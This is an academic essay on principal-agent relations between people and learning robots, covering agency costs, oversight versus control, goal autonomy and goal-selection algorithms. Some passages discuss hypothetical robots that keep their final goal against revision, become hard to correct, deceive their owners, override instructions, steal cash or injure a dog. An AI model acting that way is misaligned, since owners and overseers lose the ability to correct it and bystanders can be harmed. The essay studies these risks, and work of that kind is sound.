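# Principal-agent relations between humans and learning robots that choose their own goals

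## Principals, agents and learning robots

In a principal-agent relation, one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, and has some say over how. Economists developed the idea to describe relations between managers and shareholders, doctors and patients, and tenants and landlords. It is relevant to learning robots because people can tell such a robot what they want without specifying a task, and leave its software to decide the rest.

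An imaginary warehouse robot has wheels, an arm and a camera. On Monday a shift worker tells it to move tote 4417, a plastic bin of phone chargers, from a shelf in aisle 12 to packing station 6. The worker has named the goal, which is the state of the world the robot acts to bring about. The robot's software picks the route, grip and speed. Anyone at station 6 can see whether the tote is there.

On Tuesday the manager gives the same robot a standing instruction to keep aisle 12 productive. This instruction doesn't specify a number of totes, so the software has to decide which tasks would make the aisle productive. The robot might refill the front shelves, clear a fallen box, or charge its battery before the afternoon rush. It might also move the fast-selling goods to the entrance of the aisle, which would reduce travel but anger the pickers who had learned where everything was. The robot's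 work is also harder to check, because it can move many totes and still leave the aisle in a mess.

On Wednesday night the staff go home and leave the robot to practise whatever its own learning signal rates as useful. Its software detects that padded envelopes slip out of the gripper about half the time, so the robot spends four hours picking them up. By morning it handles them well and its gripper pads are worn, though nobody asked for either result.

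Even the Monday instruction left something open, as people's instructions to each other often do. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine an assistant who must get a document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning and who chooses a $150 courier over others charging $100 and $75. The boss specified the outcome but not the means, so the assistant probably had implied authority to spend the money. The test is whether the assistant could reasonably believe that the boss would agree. This freedom to choose the means to a goal that someone else has set is called executive autonomy. On Tuesday and Wednesday the robot also has some goal autonomy, the freedom to choose which goals to pursue.

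In their study of organisations, Fama and Jensen (1983) split a decision into four steps: initiating it, ratifying it, implementing it and monitoring the result. They proposed that firms in which the decision-makers do not bear the financial risk survive partly because their contracts assign ratifying and monitoring to different people from those who initiate and implement. On Monday a person initiates and ratifies the move, and the robot only implements it. On Tuesday the robot also initiates, and nobody ratifies its choices unless someone has built that step in. On Wednesday monitoring becomes difficult too, because the staff have no stated outcome to compare with the night's work.

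### The economic model

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and delegates some authority to decide. If both parties look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. The principal could manage this if it could see everything, so the difficulty arises when diverging interests are combined with unequal information. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, sorts this unequal information into two types.

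The first is hidden action. The agent chooses an action *a*, such as how hard to work. The result *x* depends on both *a* and luck, so the action fixes only the probabilities *p*(*x* | *a*). The principal observes *x* but not *a*, and sets in advance a fee *w*(*x*) that depends on the result. The agent then chooses the action with the best expected balance of fee against effort, so the principal has to anticipate that choice when setting the fee. Without luck, the principal could infer the action from the result, and nothing would be hidden. Arrow's examples include sharecropping. A landlord who pays a flat wage gives the tenant no reason to work hard. A fixed rent gives the tenant full incentive to work, but also all the risk from weather and prices, which the tenant is too poor to bear, so the two split the crop.

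In the other type, hidden information, the principal may see what the agent does but be unable to tell whether it was the right choice, because the agent has observed something the principal has not. Arrow notes that in a planned economy, factory managers know their factory's capacity better than the planners do, and have a motive to understate it because lower targets are easier to meet.

All this costs the principal something, and Jensen and Meckling give the cost three parts:

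agency cost = monitoring by the principal + bonding by the agent + residual loss

Bonding is what the agent spends on guarantees, such as a deposit that it forfeits if it does damage. The residual loss is the harm that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from those that would serve the principal best. A sensible principal does not try to drive that loss to zero, because reducing it also costs money. For example, suppose misplaced stock costs a warehouse $100 a day. One supervisor, paid $30 a day, cuts the loss to $40, for a total agency cost of $70. Adding a second supervisor at the same wage cuts the loss only to $25, and the total rises to $85. The owner therefore does best with one supervisor.

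Principals have three classic remedies. They can select agents with care, by interview, trial task or probation. Once the work has begun, they can offer incentives, such as piece rates or a share of the profit, or they can monitor, through close supervision and audits of procedure. *Agency Theory*, a review of the field by Zhang and Papagiannidis (2025), sets out when incentives or monitoring works better. Rules and supervision suit work where the principal can observe the agent's behaviour and results are noisy or slow to appear. Payment by result suits work where outputs are easy to measure and agents can bear some risk. But if the fee covers only some of what matters, agents put less effort into the rest. Even the best available contract therefore normally leaves the principal worse off than they would be with full information.

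Arrow acknowledged that the model fits some of its best examples badly. Because a patient cannot judge a doctor's effort, the theory implies that the doctor's fee should depend on the patient's recovery, but in practice it does not. He thought this was partly because complicated contracts are expensive to write, understand and verify, and partly because superiors judge executives, and professors judge students, on criteria that nobody could have stated in advance. The manager of aisle 12 may likewise recognize a productive aisle without being able to write down her criteria. A further question is whether a theory based on wages and effort suits a machine that has no use for wages.

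Lawyers use the word "agency" more narrowly. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, both sides must consent, and the agent must act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Desai and Riedl point out that these requirements presuppose that the principal can assess the agent, instruct it and end the relationship. Both parties must also be persons, and Powell notes that the *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of whoever uses them. An American court would therefore treat the warehouse robot as a tool, though an economist would call it an agent.

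### How a robot learns

A learning robot chooses its actions using a policy, a learned rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does. Engineers write it as π(*a* | *s*), the probability of taking action *a* in situation *s*. For the warehouse robot, *s* might be a camera image plus the angles of the arm's joints, and *a* might be a small movement of each motor, chosen many times a second. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's numerical weights.

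In reinforcement learning the adjustment comes from trial and error. After each action the training program computes a number, the reward, and the learning algorithm changes the policy so as to increase the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1

In the tote example, a designer might award one point when the tote is at station 6 and subtract a little for every second and every collision. Early attempts mostly fail. The algorithm makes actions more likely when they led to more reward than expected, and less likely when they led to less. Since a poor grip at the shelf may not reduce the reward until the tote falls twenty metres later, the algorithm has to trace rewards and penalties back along the whole chain of actions. Designers often run the early stages in simulation because a dropped tote does no damage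 there.

The reward is an objective that people specify as a proxy for their true preferences. Computer scientists call the gap between the two the value alignment problem. Desai and Riedl give the example of a self-driving car that is perfectly safe but useless because it never leaves the garage.

Learning from demonstrations needs no reward, so the designer does not have to express the task in numbers. A person steers the arm by remote control through several hundred grasps while the system records the camera images and the person's actions. The algorithm then fits a policy that reproduces the person's action in each situation. But the recordings cover only the situations the demonstrator encountered, and a small error can carry the robot into a different one, where its next action is likely to be worse.

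A policy of either kind may work for only one task. To avoid training a new one for every tote and station, engineers add the goal as another input and write π(*a* | *s*, *g*). The same network can then direct the robot to carry any tote to any station, depending on the *g* it receives, which might be a coordinate, a picture of the desired result or a sentence. Such a goal-conditioned policy does not determine where *g* comes from, so either a worker or another program can supply it.

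On Tuesday that other program might be a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, often text and images from the internet, which engineers put to many uses. Used as a planner, it receives the manager's sentence and a picture of the aisle and produces a list of steps: clear the box at bay 3, refill bay 1, go and charge. Each step goes to the goal-conditioned policy as its next *g*. Desai and Riedl observe that older software agents had a finite set of possible responses, even if it was too large to test in full, whereas a language model can produce any sentence at all. A robot's body narrows this a good deal, since the robot can't carry out a plan it lacks the skills for, but nobody can list in advance all the goals such a planner might produce.

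When a robot learns matters as much as how it learns. Many robots learn only before deployment. The maker trains the policy, freezes the weights, tests the result and ships it, so the robot in the warehouse runs the same policy that the testers examined. If the robot keeps learning during deployment, its weights change on site, and the test report describes an earlier version of the machine. In a common intermediate arrangement, robots send their recordings back to the maker, who retrains the policy centrally and issues an update, ideally after new tests. The timing of learning does not determine how freely a robot chooses its goals. For example, a planner with frozen weights can pick a new goal every minute, while a robot that learns all day may only get better at moving the totes that people assign to it.

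### One robot, several principals

The story of aisle 12 had a worker and a manager, but there is at least one more party. The designer, usually a manufacturer together with the firms that supply its software, sets the reward, the training data and the limits on speed and force. The owner or operator, here the warehouse company, buys the robot, decides where it runs and writes its standing instructions. The user is whoever gives it a task at a given moment. All three are principals because the robot acts on behalf of each, but they want different things. The manufacturer wants varied recordings for its next model and no publicized accidents. The warehouse company wants throughput. The picker at station 6 wants her tote now, even if fetching it makes the robot's route worse for everyone else.

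Economists call this the multiple-principal problem, or common agency. It adds to the original problem because the principals also have private information and conflicting interests among themselves. Each may try to steer the agent towards its own goals. Each may also monitor too little because it believes another is doing so. For example, the manufacturer may assume that the operator watches the robots on site, while the operator assumes that the manufacturer has tested for everything that matters. Or they may both pay for the same checks. A human agent can gain freedom by playing quarrelling principals off against each other. A robot can end up poorly supervised without doing this, if two people give it instructions that cannot both be met and nobody has decided whose come first. One remedy is for the principals to hand supervision to a single body that roughly represents them all.

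Other people bear the consequences without being principals. A cleaner in the aisle, a visiting lorry driver and, once a robot leaves the building, anyone on the pavement can get hurt by a machine that isn't acting for them. Arrow would include even them in the model, because he counts the careless driver in a collision as the agent and the person harmed as the principal, though he grants that this "may seem an odd use of language". It is better to keep the groups separate, because a principal can instruct the robot, reconfigure it or get rid of it, while a passer-by can do little more than step aside, and depends for protection on the law and on the principals' care. The same person may move between the groups within an hour. The picker is a user when she calls for a tote and a bystander when another team's robot comes round the corner.

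### Oversight and control

Jensen and Meckling use "monitoring" to mean both watching the agent and restricting what it can do through budget limits, pay policies and operating rules. For robots, it is useful to separate these into oversight, which is people's ability to know what a robot is doing and to judge it, and control, which is their ability to change or stop what it is doing.

Oversight and control can each exist without the other. A technician in a distant office has oversight without control if she can see every goal that the robot in aisle 12 selects but has no working way to intervene. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) mentions a broken stop button as such a case. A cleaner who doesn't know what the robot is trying to do, but can reach its working emergency button, has control without oversight. He can halt the robot, but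 he may press the button too late or for no reason because he cannot tell a dangerous manoeuvre from a harmless one.

Researchers do not use the words uniformly. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person needs both abilities, which they call epistemic access and causal power, for oversight to be effective. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise define human oversight to include intervening as well as monitoring. They want the two together because an organisation that makes someone responsible for preventing harm, without giving them the means to prevent it, creates an illusion of human control.

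Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, separate control from oversight mainly by timing. Control works before or during operation to prevent failures, while oversight means reviewing what has happened or setting policy from above. Their example of control without human oversight in the moment is an automated fuel-injector pump, which runs too fast for anyone to follow, so engineers define its limits in advance and build them in. This works because engineers can describe a pump and its possible states completely, which is harder to do for an aisle full of people and cardboard.

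The timing matters most when the robot practises at night. A manager who reads its log at seven in the morning has oversight of the night's practice but can no longer change it. She could control it only before she went home, by locking the gate at the end of the aisle, capping the arm's force and deciding which shelves to leave stocked.

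## What it means for a robot to choose its own goals

A locked gate and a cap on its arm's force limit what a warehouse robot can do, but within those limits its software still chooses padded envelopes over everything else in the aisle. How far this counts as the robot's own choice depends on how much people had already decided. They may leave it to choose anything from its route to its overall purpose.

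### Grades of choice

The smallest choice is one of means, such as Monday's route with tote 4417. The robot has slightly more freedom when it also sets subgoals, which are states it must bring about on the way to the goal the worker named. If a fallen box blocks the aisle, an empty floor at bay 3 becomes a subgoal. The robot pursues it just as it pursues the delivery, but only because the tote has to get past. If the worker cancels the delivery, the robot no longer has a reason to move the box.

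Choosing which skill to practise is a larger step, because no assigned task determines the answer. Nobody had ordered anything on Wednesday that required a better grip on envelopes. Choosing which task a purpose calls for is a larger step still. A purpose, such as the manager's wish for a productive aisle, is what a designer or user wants from the robot, stated independently of any particular setting. Software that turns this wish into a list of jobs affects other people's goods and working day, whereas practice mostly changes what the robot can do later.

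The furthest a robot could go is to revise its final goal, the goal it pursues as an end in itself. If the robot's final goal is productivity, it is only choosing a task when it rearranges the shelves to increase productivity. It would change its final goal if it gave up on productivity and worked to keep the aisle quiet instead.

Castelfranchi's *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995) divides this range in two. An agent with executive autonomy chooses its means and subgoals, while one with motivational autonomy, which Castelfranchi later called goal autonomy, has goals of its own. Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* links the level of autonomy to how much a person delegates, so the same machine can have more or less autonomy with each instruction.

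### Where an agent's goals come from

In the lecture *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, Castelfranchi (2011) described autonomy as a relation. An agent is autonomous from someone, with respect to some goal and in some context. The warehouse robot might be autonomous from the picker in its choice of route, but not from the traffic software that reserves the aisles.

He also listed where goals come from. Designers can build them in, or the agent can learn them, work them out as means to something else, or adopt them because it believes that someone else has them. Orders and requests work through adoption, so an agent with goal autonomy need not be selfish. But the agent needs some motive to adopt a goal, and if it has a choice, it can refuse. A principal who gives a robot goal autonomy therefore depends on the robot having a motive to adopt her goals.

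*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) defines autonomy in terms of motivations. It sorts everything in the world into three nested classes. An object is anything with features and possible actions. An agent is an object that serves a goal. A coffee cup is an agent while it holds someone's coffee, and only an object when nobody has a use for it. An autonomous agent also has motivations, which are standing preferences that can generate goals. Greed, for example, can generate the goal of robbing a bank, though greed itself doesn't specify any particular state of the world.

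The definition is meant to stop a regress. If every agent got its goals from another agent, no goal would have an origin, so some agents must generate their own. Luck and d'Inverno conclude that autonomy is all or nothing, since an agent either has motivations or lacks them. Even if an engineer writes the motivations into a robot, the goals they generate still count as the robot's own. The definition doesn't specify how a motivation produces a goal, which depends on the algorithms in the next section.

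Many engineers use "autonomy" to mean how well a machine manages without help. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe point out in *Autonomy* that this is independence, which comes in degrees and can vary separately from whether the machine generates its own goals. A robot that delivers assigned totes for a month without assistance is very independent but generates no goals. Another robot might need a person to open every door and still decide for itself where to go.

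### Four disputed cases

A robot vacuum cleaner stops halfway across a living room, drives to its dock and charges. The occupant wanted a clean floor. The designer wanted a machine that doesn't run out of power away from its dock, so the designer set the goal of staying charged and the software chose only when to recharge. Luck and d'Inverno would still call the machine autonomous if its design resembled one of their own examples, a robot that fits tyres on a production line. One of that robot's motivations is "hunger", which means maintaining its power level. When power runs low, the robot generates a new goal of recharging, which replaces its goal of attaching tyres.

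A sceptic would answer that charging is only a subgoal of cleaning, because a vacuum cleaner with a flat battery can't clean. Designers can make charging either a subgoal or a separate goal. *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2014) considers software that handles both achievement goals, such as a clean floor, and maintenance goals, such as a battery above 15 per cent. The two designs will usually behave alike, so watching the machine may not show which one it uses. They would differ if the battery ran low when the occupant needed five more minutes of cleaning before guests arrived and was happy to carry the machine to its dock afterwards. Software that treated charge purely as a means to cleaning would carry on if it had this information, while software with a separate maintenance goal would still head for the dock.

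A driverless car taking a passenger to a railway station meets a traffic jam and turns onto another road. The passenger set the goal, so almost everyone would agree that the car has only executive autonomy. *Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2020) uses self-driving cars as an example of the same limited autonomy. People may still disagree about what the passenger asked for. The detour serves her goal if she wanted to catch a train, but not if she wanted to see the coast road. The operator may also have programmed the cars to spread out across the city to prevent jams, in which case the detour serves a goal that neither the passenger nor the car set.

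An idle robot arm in a laboratory starts, unprompted, to practise grasping a mug. Its designer wrote a learning signal that rewards growing competence, and the mug happened to offer the most progress. One can say that the designer set the goal of improving and the mug was a means to it, or that the designer had no goal about mugs and could not have predicted one. In *What if*, a discussion of robots that create novel goals, Rolf and Crook separate two questions that this dispute conflates. The goal is new to an observer, because an engineer who finds the arm busy needs a new explanation of its behaviour. Whether it is also new inside the machine depends on whether the software has formed a representation of a held mug and uses it to steer the arm. A policy that drifts towards mugs because touching them raises the reward might have no such representation.

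In the last case, a warehouse robot is carrying a tote when its camera detects spilled oil on a walkway. Its planner ranks the spill above the delivery, so the robot puts down the tote and blocks the walkway. The software has replaced the goal the worker set, and she may well complain that the robot disobeyed her. The manager may reply that her own standing instruction covered the spill, because an aisle where people slip is not productive. Part of their disagreement is about whose instruction comes first. But if neither instruction mentions spills, the ranking may come from the foundation model's training text, in which case nobody in the warehouse set the goal.

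The psychologist Muraven (2017) would see the interruption as good design. People keep monitoring their surroundings while they work, and switch tasks when a cue signals something more important. In *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, he recommends the same for machines so that they don't persist with a task that no longer makes sense. He accepts that such a machine would be easier to distract and less efficient, so a robot that stopped for every puddle would deliver fewer totes.

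In all four cases the software works from an instruction, a learning signal or training data that people supplied. A machine that could revise its final goal would be different from these, but many writers on the long-term risks of AI argue that a rational machine would never revise its final goal.

### Would a rational agent change its final goal?

Totschnig attributes the argument to Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and several others, and calls it the finality argument. With two assumptions that its critics have brought into the open, it has five premises:

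1. A rational agent has one well-defined final goal.
2. It rates every possible action, including a change to its own goal, by how well the action serves the final goal it has now.
3. If it changes its final goal, it will afterwards do less to achieve the old one.
4. It can predict this, and it always takes the action it rates highest.
5. What it learns about the world does not alter the final goal itself.

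In the usual formulation, a utility function *U* scores every outcome, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected score. Such an agent will never change its final goal, because it uses *U* to evaluate the change. Suppose *U* counts delivered totes and the agent considers replacing it with *V*, which counts tidy shelves. The agent expects to deliver 1,000 totes next week if it keeps *U*, but only 200 if it adopts *V*, because it would spend most of the week tidying.

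E[*U* | keep *U*] = 1,000 > E[*U* | adopt *V*] = 200

A week of tidying would score well on *V*, but the agent does not yet have *V* when it decides, so it keeps *U*.

This is alarming if the goal is a bad one. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine whose final goal is to make paper clips, and which converts the whole universe into them. But if designers manage to specify a good goal, a machine would go on serving people however capable it became.

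Totschnig discusses two obvious objections and finds neither conclusive. The first is that people change their ultimate aims, as when someone gives up a political cause for her family. Defenders answer that the human mind is a muddle of instincts and social influences, so she never had a single final goal. The second is that refusing ever to reconsider a goal looks unintelligent. Defenders reply that this may be true only of human intelligence.

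Muraven proposes deliberately building machines with several independent goals that compete for control, partly because a badly specified goal does less damage when it is one of many. This rejects the premise that a rational agent has one final goal. Having several goals would not necessarily make the deepest ones easy for the machine to change. Muraven expects them to become so entangled during training that removing one afterwards would probably wreck the system, which would make it hard for people to correct. His evidence comes from human psychology, and he reports no tests on robots.

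Totschnig himself disputes the premise that learning leaves the final goal alone. He argues first that an agent understands its goal through its understanding of the world, so a change in that understanding can also change what the goal means. The paper-clip machine would eventually have to decide whether something still counts as a paper clip when no paper is left to clip. Technical definitions don't avoid the problem. The metre is defined in terms of light, vacuum and seconds, and these terms rest on scientific theories that might turn out to be wrong. A goal written in terms of "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, would puzzle anyone who received it today. On this view no goal is completely well defined, so Totschnig also rejects part of the first premise.

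Totschnig thinks people have little control over a learning machine whose goal stays the same in name, because they cannot predict how it will come to interpret their words. He regards this reinterpretation as full autonomy for all practical purposes.

Totschnig's second argument is about whether the agent accepts the goal at all. A machine with a general understanding of the world would understand that a goal has force only because of some value behind it, so it would adopt only goals that seemed valid given the values it recognized. Totschnig calls this argument incontrovertible, but it is the weaker of the two. A machine could understand that nothing justifies its goal and still have no motive to drop it, since by the second premise it would use that same goal to judge whether to drop it. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues that superintelligent agents with essentially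 arbitrary goals could exist. If so, understanding alone doesn't guarantee that a machine will change its goal, though a particular machine might.

Totschnig accuses his opponents of picturing future AI as a more powerful version of today's programs. The research ethicist Segerdahl (2022) points out that the alternative is to picture it as a version of ourselves, and asks whether finding the right human self-image to project onto machines is a meaningful aim.

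The computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, rejects the premise that the agent predicts correctly and always takes the action it rates highest. A perfect model of the world would have to be as complex as the world, so any real agent will sometimes misjudge what an action does and might change its utility function without expecting to. For example, a robot might install a map update that also overwrites the numbers it uses to rank tasks. Real systems also have good reasons not to maximize. When time is short, they may settle for a good-enough action found quickly, and when the outcome is uncertain, they may prefer a safe action to a risky one with a higher expected score. An agent that reasons like this might change its utility function deliberately.

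Dennis also doubts that an agent needs a changeable final goal to be fully autonomous. She imagines a machine that always aims at the good of humanity and adopts or drops every other goal to serve that aim. Its utility function never changes, but many people would call it fully autonomous. The source of its values matters more to its principals. If people can impose values on a machine and specify them accurately, Dennis thinks it could be both fully autonomous and friendly. If the machine acquires its own values, people lose the guarantee that it will be friendly.

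Little of this describes the robot in aisle 12 directly. Its reward function and instructions normally sit outside the policy, where people can edit them, and the policy never compares *U* with *V*. Totschnig claims only that a fully autonomous machine is possible in principle, and he says the goals of present systems stay fixed because each system's knowledge covers only one domain. A self-driving car, for example, cannot learn anything that would make driving to the station seem pointless. That reason has weakened since he wrote, because a planner built on a foundation model draws on text about almost everything. His point about meaning also applies to such a planner on a small scale. If an update changes what the planner counts as "productive", the robot will respond differently to an instruction with the same wording.

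### Would an autonomous robot be ethical?

Hooker and Kim (2019) argue in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* that a machine with its own goals would have to treat people well, which neither Totschnig nor Dennis claims. They first distinguish autonomy from independence. A care robot that microwaves its owner's cat to make dinner is independent, because nobody controls how it carries out its task, but in their view it is not autonomous.

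Hooker and Kim hold that an autonomous action can be explained both by physical causes and by the agent's reasons. Holding one's breath to stop hiccups has both explanations, while a hiccup has only physical causes. They argue that reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent, and that ethical principles are conditions for coherence. An unethical action therefore cannot be explained by reasons, so it cannot be autonomous.

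The main condition, which comes from Kant, is that an agent must be able to suppose that everyone with the same reasons acts the same way, without this defeating those reasons. Lying whenever it is convenient fails this test, because if everyone did it, nobody would believe the lies. The test applies equally to machines. A driverless ambulance might use its siren to save time in non-emergencies. If all ambulances did this, other drivers would ignore sirens and the siren would save no time. A designer could disguise the problem by writing a separate rule for each pair of addresses and each hour of the day, since each rule would apply too rarely to affect other drivers. Hooker and Kim therefore insist on testing the real reason in its most general form.

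Few learning robots could meet this standard. Hooker and Kim count the output of a neural network as a cause of the robot's behaviour, not a reason for it. To be autonomous in their sense, a robot would also have to generate reasons and check them against the ethical principles.

The strongest objection is that Hooker and Kim make their conclusion true by definition. If a robot sets its own goals and deceives its owner to achieve them, they can say that it was merely independent rather than autonomous, but that makes the owner no safer. Their step from coherence to ethics is also questionable. "It was convenient" explains why someone told a lie, even if the lie would fail as a general policy. Hooker and Kim acknowledge that they offer no engineering solution and say that a better concept of autonomy has to come first. They do not claim that anyone can build an autonomous machine in their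 sense. Their account is more useful as a design requirement for robots that select goals, which should give their reasons in a form general enough for people to test.

Rolf and Crook think designers cannot write a complete list of goals or ethical rules for a robot, because nobody can foresee every situation. Longer lists are also more likely to contain rules that conflict. Rolf and Crook suggest instead that a robot derive both its goals and its ethics from a value system. Some values would concern the robot itself, such as keeping its battery charged. Others would be social, such as empathy, obedience and the need for acceptance, and people's reactions to the robot would shape these social values. The software would predict which future state has the highest value and make that state a goal. A household robot with nothing to do might predict that a cake would make its owner happy, and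 bake one.

The same process could go wrong in everyday situations. The robot might use ingredients a visitor is allergic to, or notice that the neighbours' barking dog annoys the robot's owner and injure the dog to silence it. The robot could also cause harm while following instructions. If the owner sends a purely domestic robot to fetch cash and the bank's machine is broken, the robot might steal the money, because at home it could always take whatever its owner wanted.

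In this design the robot evaluates instructions as it evaluates its own ideas, and obedience is only one of the values it weighs, so other values could outweigh an owner's order. Giving obedience more weight would not make the robot safe, because its conduct would then depend more on who gives the orders. Rolf and Crook cite Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which ordinary people gave what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. They think that robots which learn ethics from their social surroundings could fail in similar ways, and that people might have to accept this if they want machines with human-level autonomy. Their paper is a thought experiment, and they do not argue that anyone should build such robots.

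## How learning robots generate and select goals

Rolf and Crook's cake-baking robot is imaginary, but engineers have built simpler machines that choose what to practise. Researchers call them autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "end". In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021), Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues define autotelic agents as agents that set their own goals and learn to achieve them using their own learning signals. They think an agent that decided everything for itself and ignored people's needs would be useless and perhaps dangerous. But people can steer an autotelic agent by influencing which goals it represents and how it chooses among them.

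The idea of robots choosing their own goals developed in a field that models robot learning on how children learn. Jürgen Schmidhuber published early algorithms for artificial curiosity around 1990. Researchers largely overlooked them until 2004, when Barto, Singh and colleagues borrowed the concept of intrinsic motivation from psychology. In robotics, this means a learning signal that comes from novelty, surprise or growing competence rather than from an outside task. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) recount this history and propose a strict definition of an open-ended process. From time to time, and without end, it must produce things that an observer considers new. No finite experiment can confirm that a robot does this, so "open-ended" usually describes the designers' aim.

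### The practice loop

The warehouse robot that practised overnight could have repeated a loop of five steps:

1. The software represents the possible goals, for example as a list of objects to lift.
2. It samples one goal from the list, such as a padded envelope.
3. The goal-conditioned policy attempts the goal.
4. A program measures the result, perhaps by checking a camera image for an envelope in the gripper.
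5. The learning algorithm updates the policy, and another algorithm updates the probability of sampling each goal next time.

Designers have a great deal of influence over the first step, because the software can't select a goal it can't represent. A designer might supply a fixed list of goals, a range of positions for the gripper, or a rule for recognizing new goals. Robohub's *Future robots will learn through curiosity and self-generated goals* (2016), which announced a European research project called GOAL-Robots, defines a goal as an internal representation of a state or event. The robot must be able to activate this representation when it isn't perceiving that state or event, and the representation must then guide its attention, behaviour and learning.

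Designers also influence the fourth and fifth steps. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) points out that engineers still build the signal or generator that defines progress in both curiosity-driven and autotelic systems.

### What the practice is for

Practice is useful to people if it prepares the robot for jobs they will give it later. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, express this by dividing the robot's activity into two phases. In the intrinsic phase the robot explores without an assigned task. In the extrinsic phase it attempts tasks drawn at random from all those that a user might set in the same environment. The aim of the intrinsic phase is to find the controller that will perform best in the extrinsic phase:

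θ∗ = arg max over θ of E[*R*(*g*)], where *g* ~ τ(*g*) and *a* ~ π(*a* | *s*, *g*, θ)

θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the robot's controller, such as the weights of a neural network. *g* is a goal, and τ(*g*) is the probability that a user will set it. The sign ~ means "drawn from". As before, π is the goal-conditioned policy that chooses action *a* in situation *s*. *R*(*g*) is the total reward, which measures how well the robot does on that goal. E is the average over both the goals that users might set and the chance variation in the robot's attempts at them. "Arg max" means the values of θ that make this average as high as possible, and θ∗ stands for those values.

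Researchers can use this formula to grade a robot after it has practised, but the robot cannot use it to decide what to practise because it doesn't know τ, the jobs people will want done. It needs a substitute signal that it can compute from its own experience.

*REAL-X* (Cartoni, Montella and colleagues, 2020) examines a simulated benchmark for this problem. The benchmark combines challenges that researchers usually tackle separately, including exploration, learning about objects and generating goals.

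### Novelty, surprise and competence

A novelty signal measures how much an observation differs from those in the robot's memory. It can be calculated from a simple count. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses 1/√(*N* + 1), where *N* is the number of times the system has tried a given skill on a given object. The signal is 1 before the first attempt, 0.5 after three attempts and 0.1 after 99.

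A surprise signal measures the error of a world model, a program that predicts what will happen after an action. If the model predicts that a push will move a tote 10 centimetres and the tote moves 25, the error is 15 centimetres.

A competence signal measures improvement at a goal. If *C*(*t*) is the robot's success rate at time *t*, the signal after a further period of practice *h* is:

Δ*C* = *C*(*t* + *h*) − *C*(*t*)

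A competence signal, which rewards a robot for getting better at controlling something, is one form of what researchers call learning progress. It works better than a surprise signal when something is unpredictable but the robot can't learn from it. For example, a strip of loose plastic film in a draught moves differently every time, so a robot rewarded for surprise could keep poking at it for hours. A competence signal would fade because the robot would not get better at controlling the film.

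Designers can also combine signals. *tinyDSM* (2026), a design for very small robots with little computing power, rates each skill by multiplying its novelty, progress and difficulty. A low value for any one factor pulls down the whole rating, so a skill that is new but shows almost no progress gets little practice.

### Choosing goals by learning progress

Suppose the warehouse robot can practise lifting a plastic tote, standing an empty drinks bottle upright, or untangling a charger cable. For each goal, the software compares the success rate in an earlier batch of attempts with the rate in a later batch. It then samples goals in proportion to the difference.

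| Goal | Earlier success | Later success | Progress | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lift tote | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0% |
| B: stand bottle upright | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 80% |
| C: untangle cable | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 20% |

The three progress values add up to 0.25, so B gets 80% of the practice and C gets 20%. The robot spends no time on A, which it has almost mastered. It would also spend no time on an impossible goal, because success there would stay at zero. When the robot approaches its limit on B, progress on B will slow and C will receive a larger share, so the rule produces a curriculum without anyone having to design it.

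This works only if the software measures progress accurately. A success rate based on 20 attempts is a rough estimate, and progress is the difference between two such estimates. If a robot's true success rate on A stays at 0.95, it could easily succeed 18 times in one batch and 20 times in the next. The software would record progress of 0.10 on A, twice the real progress on C. A would then get 29 per cent of the practice, B 57 per cent and C 14 per cent.

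More attempts would reduce the random error, but halving it takes four times as many, and a physical robot is slow. The robot arm in *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) made 456 attempts in six hours. At that pace, two batches of 20 attempts on each of eight tasks would take more than four hours, and the policy would keep changing during that time.

Designers usually smooth the measurements instead. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning of Multiple Interrelated Tasks* (2019) uses a moving average of progress with a smoothing factor of 0.1, so each new average is nine tenths of the old average plus one tenth of the newest measurement. The false gain of 0.10 on A would raise its average by only 0.01. The drawback is that the average takes about seven updates to move halfway towards a real change.

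The same system selects goals with a softmax rule, which divides each goal's score by a constant and makes the goal's probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of the result. If the constant is 0.1, the progress values in the table give A 10 per cent of the practice, B 74 per cent and C 16 per cent. Practising A may still be useful, because it could reveal that worn gripper pads have made the robot worse at lifting totes, whereas under strictly proportional sampling the robot would stop attempting A.

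Progress on a single goal can also understate that goal's value. If a robot must open a drawer to reach anything inside, more practice at opening it may barely improve the robot's success with drawers but help it a lot with the contents. One version of the 2019 system therefore gives a goal extra value for the progress it makes possible on other goals.

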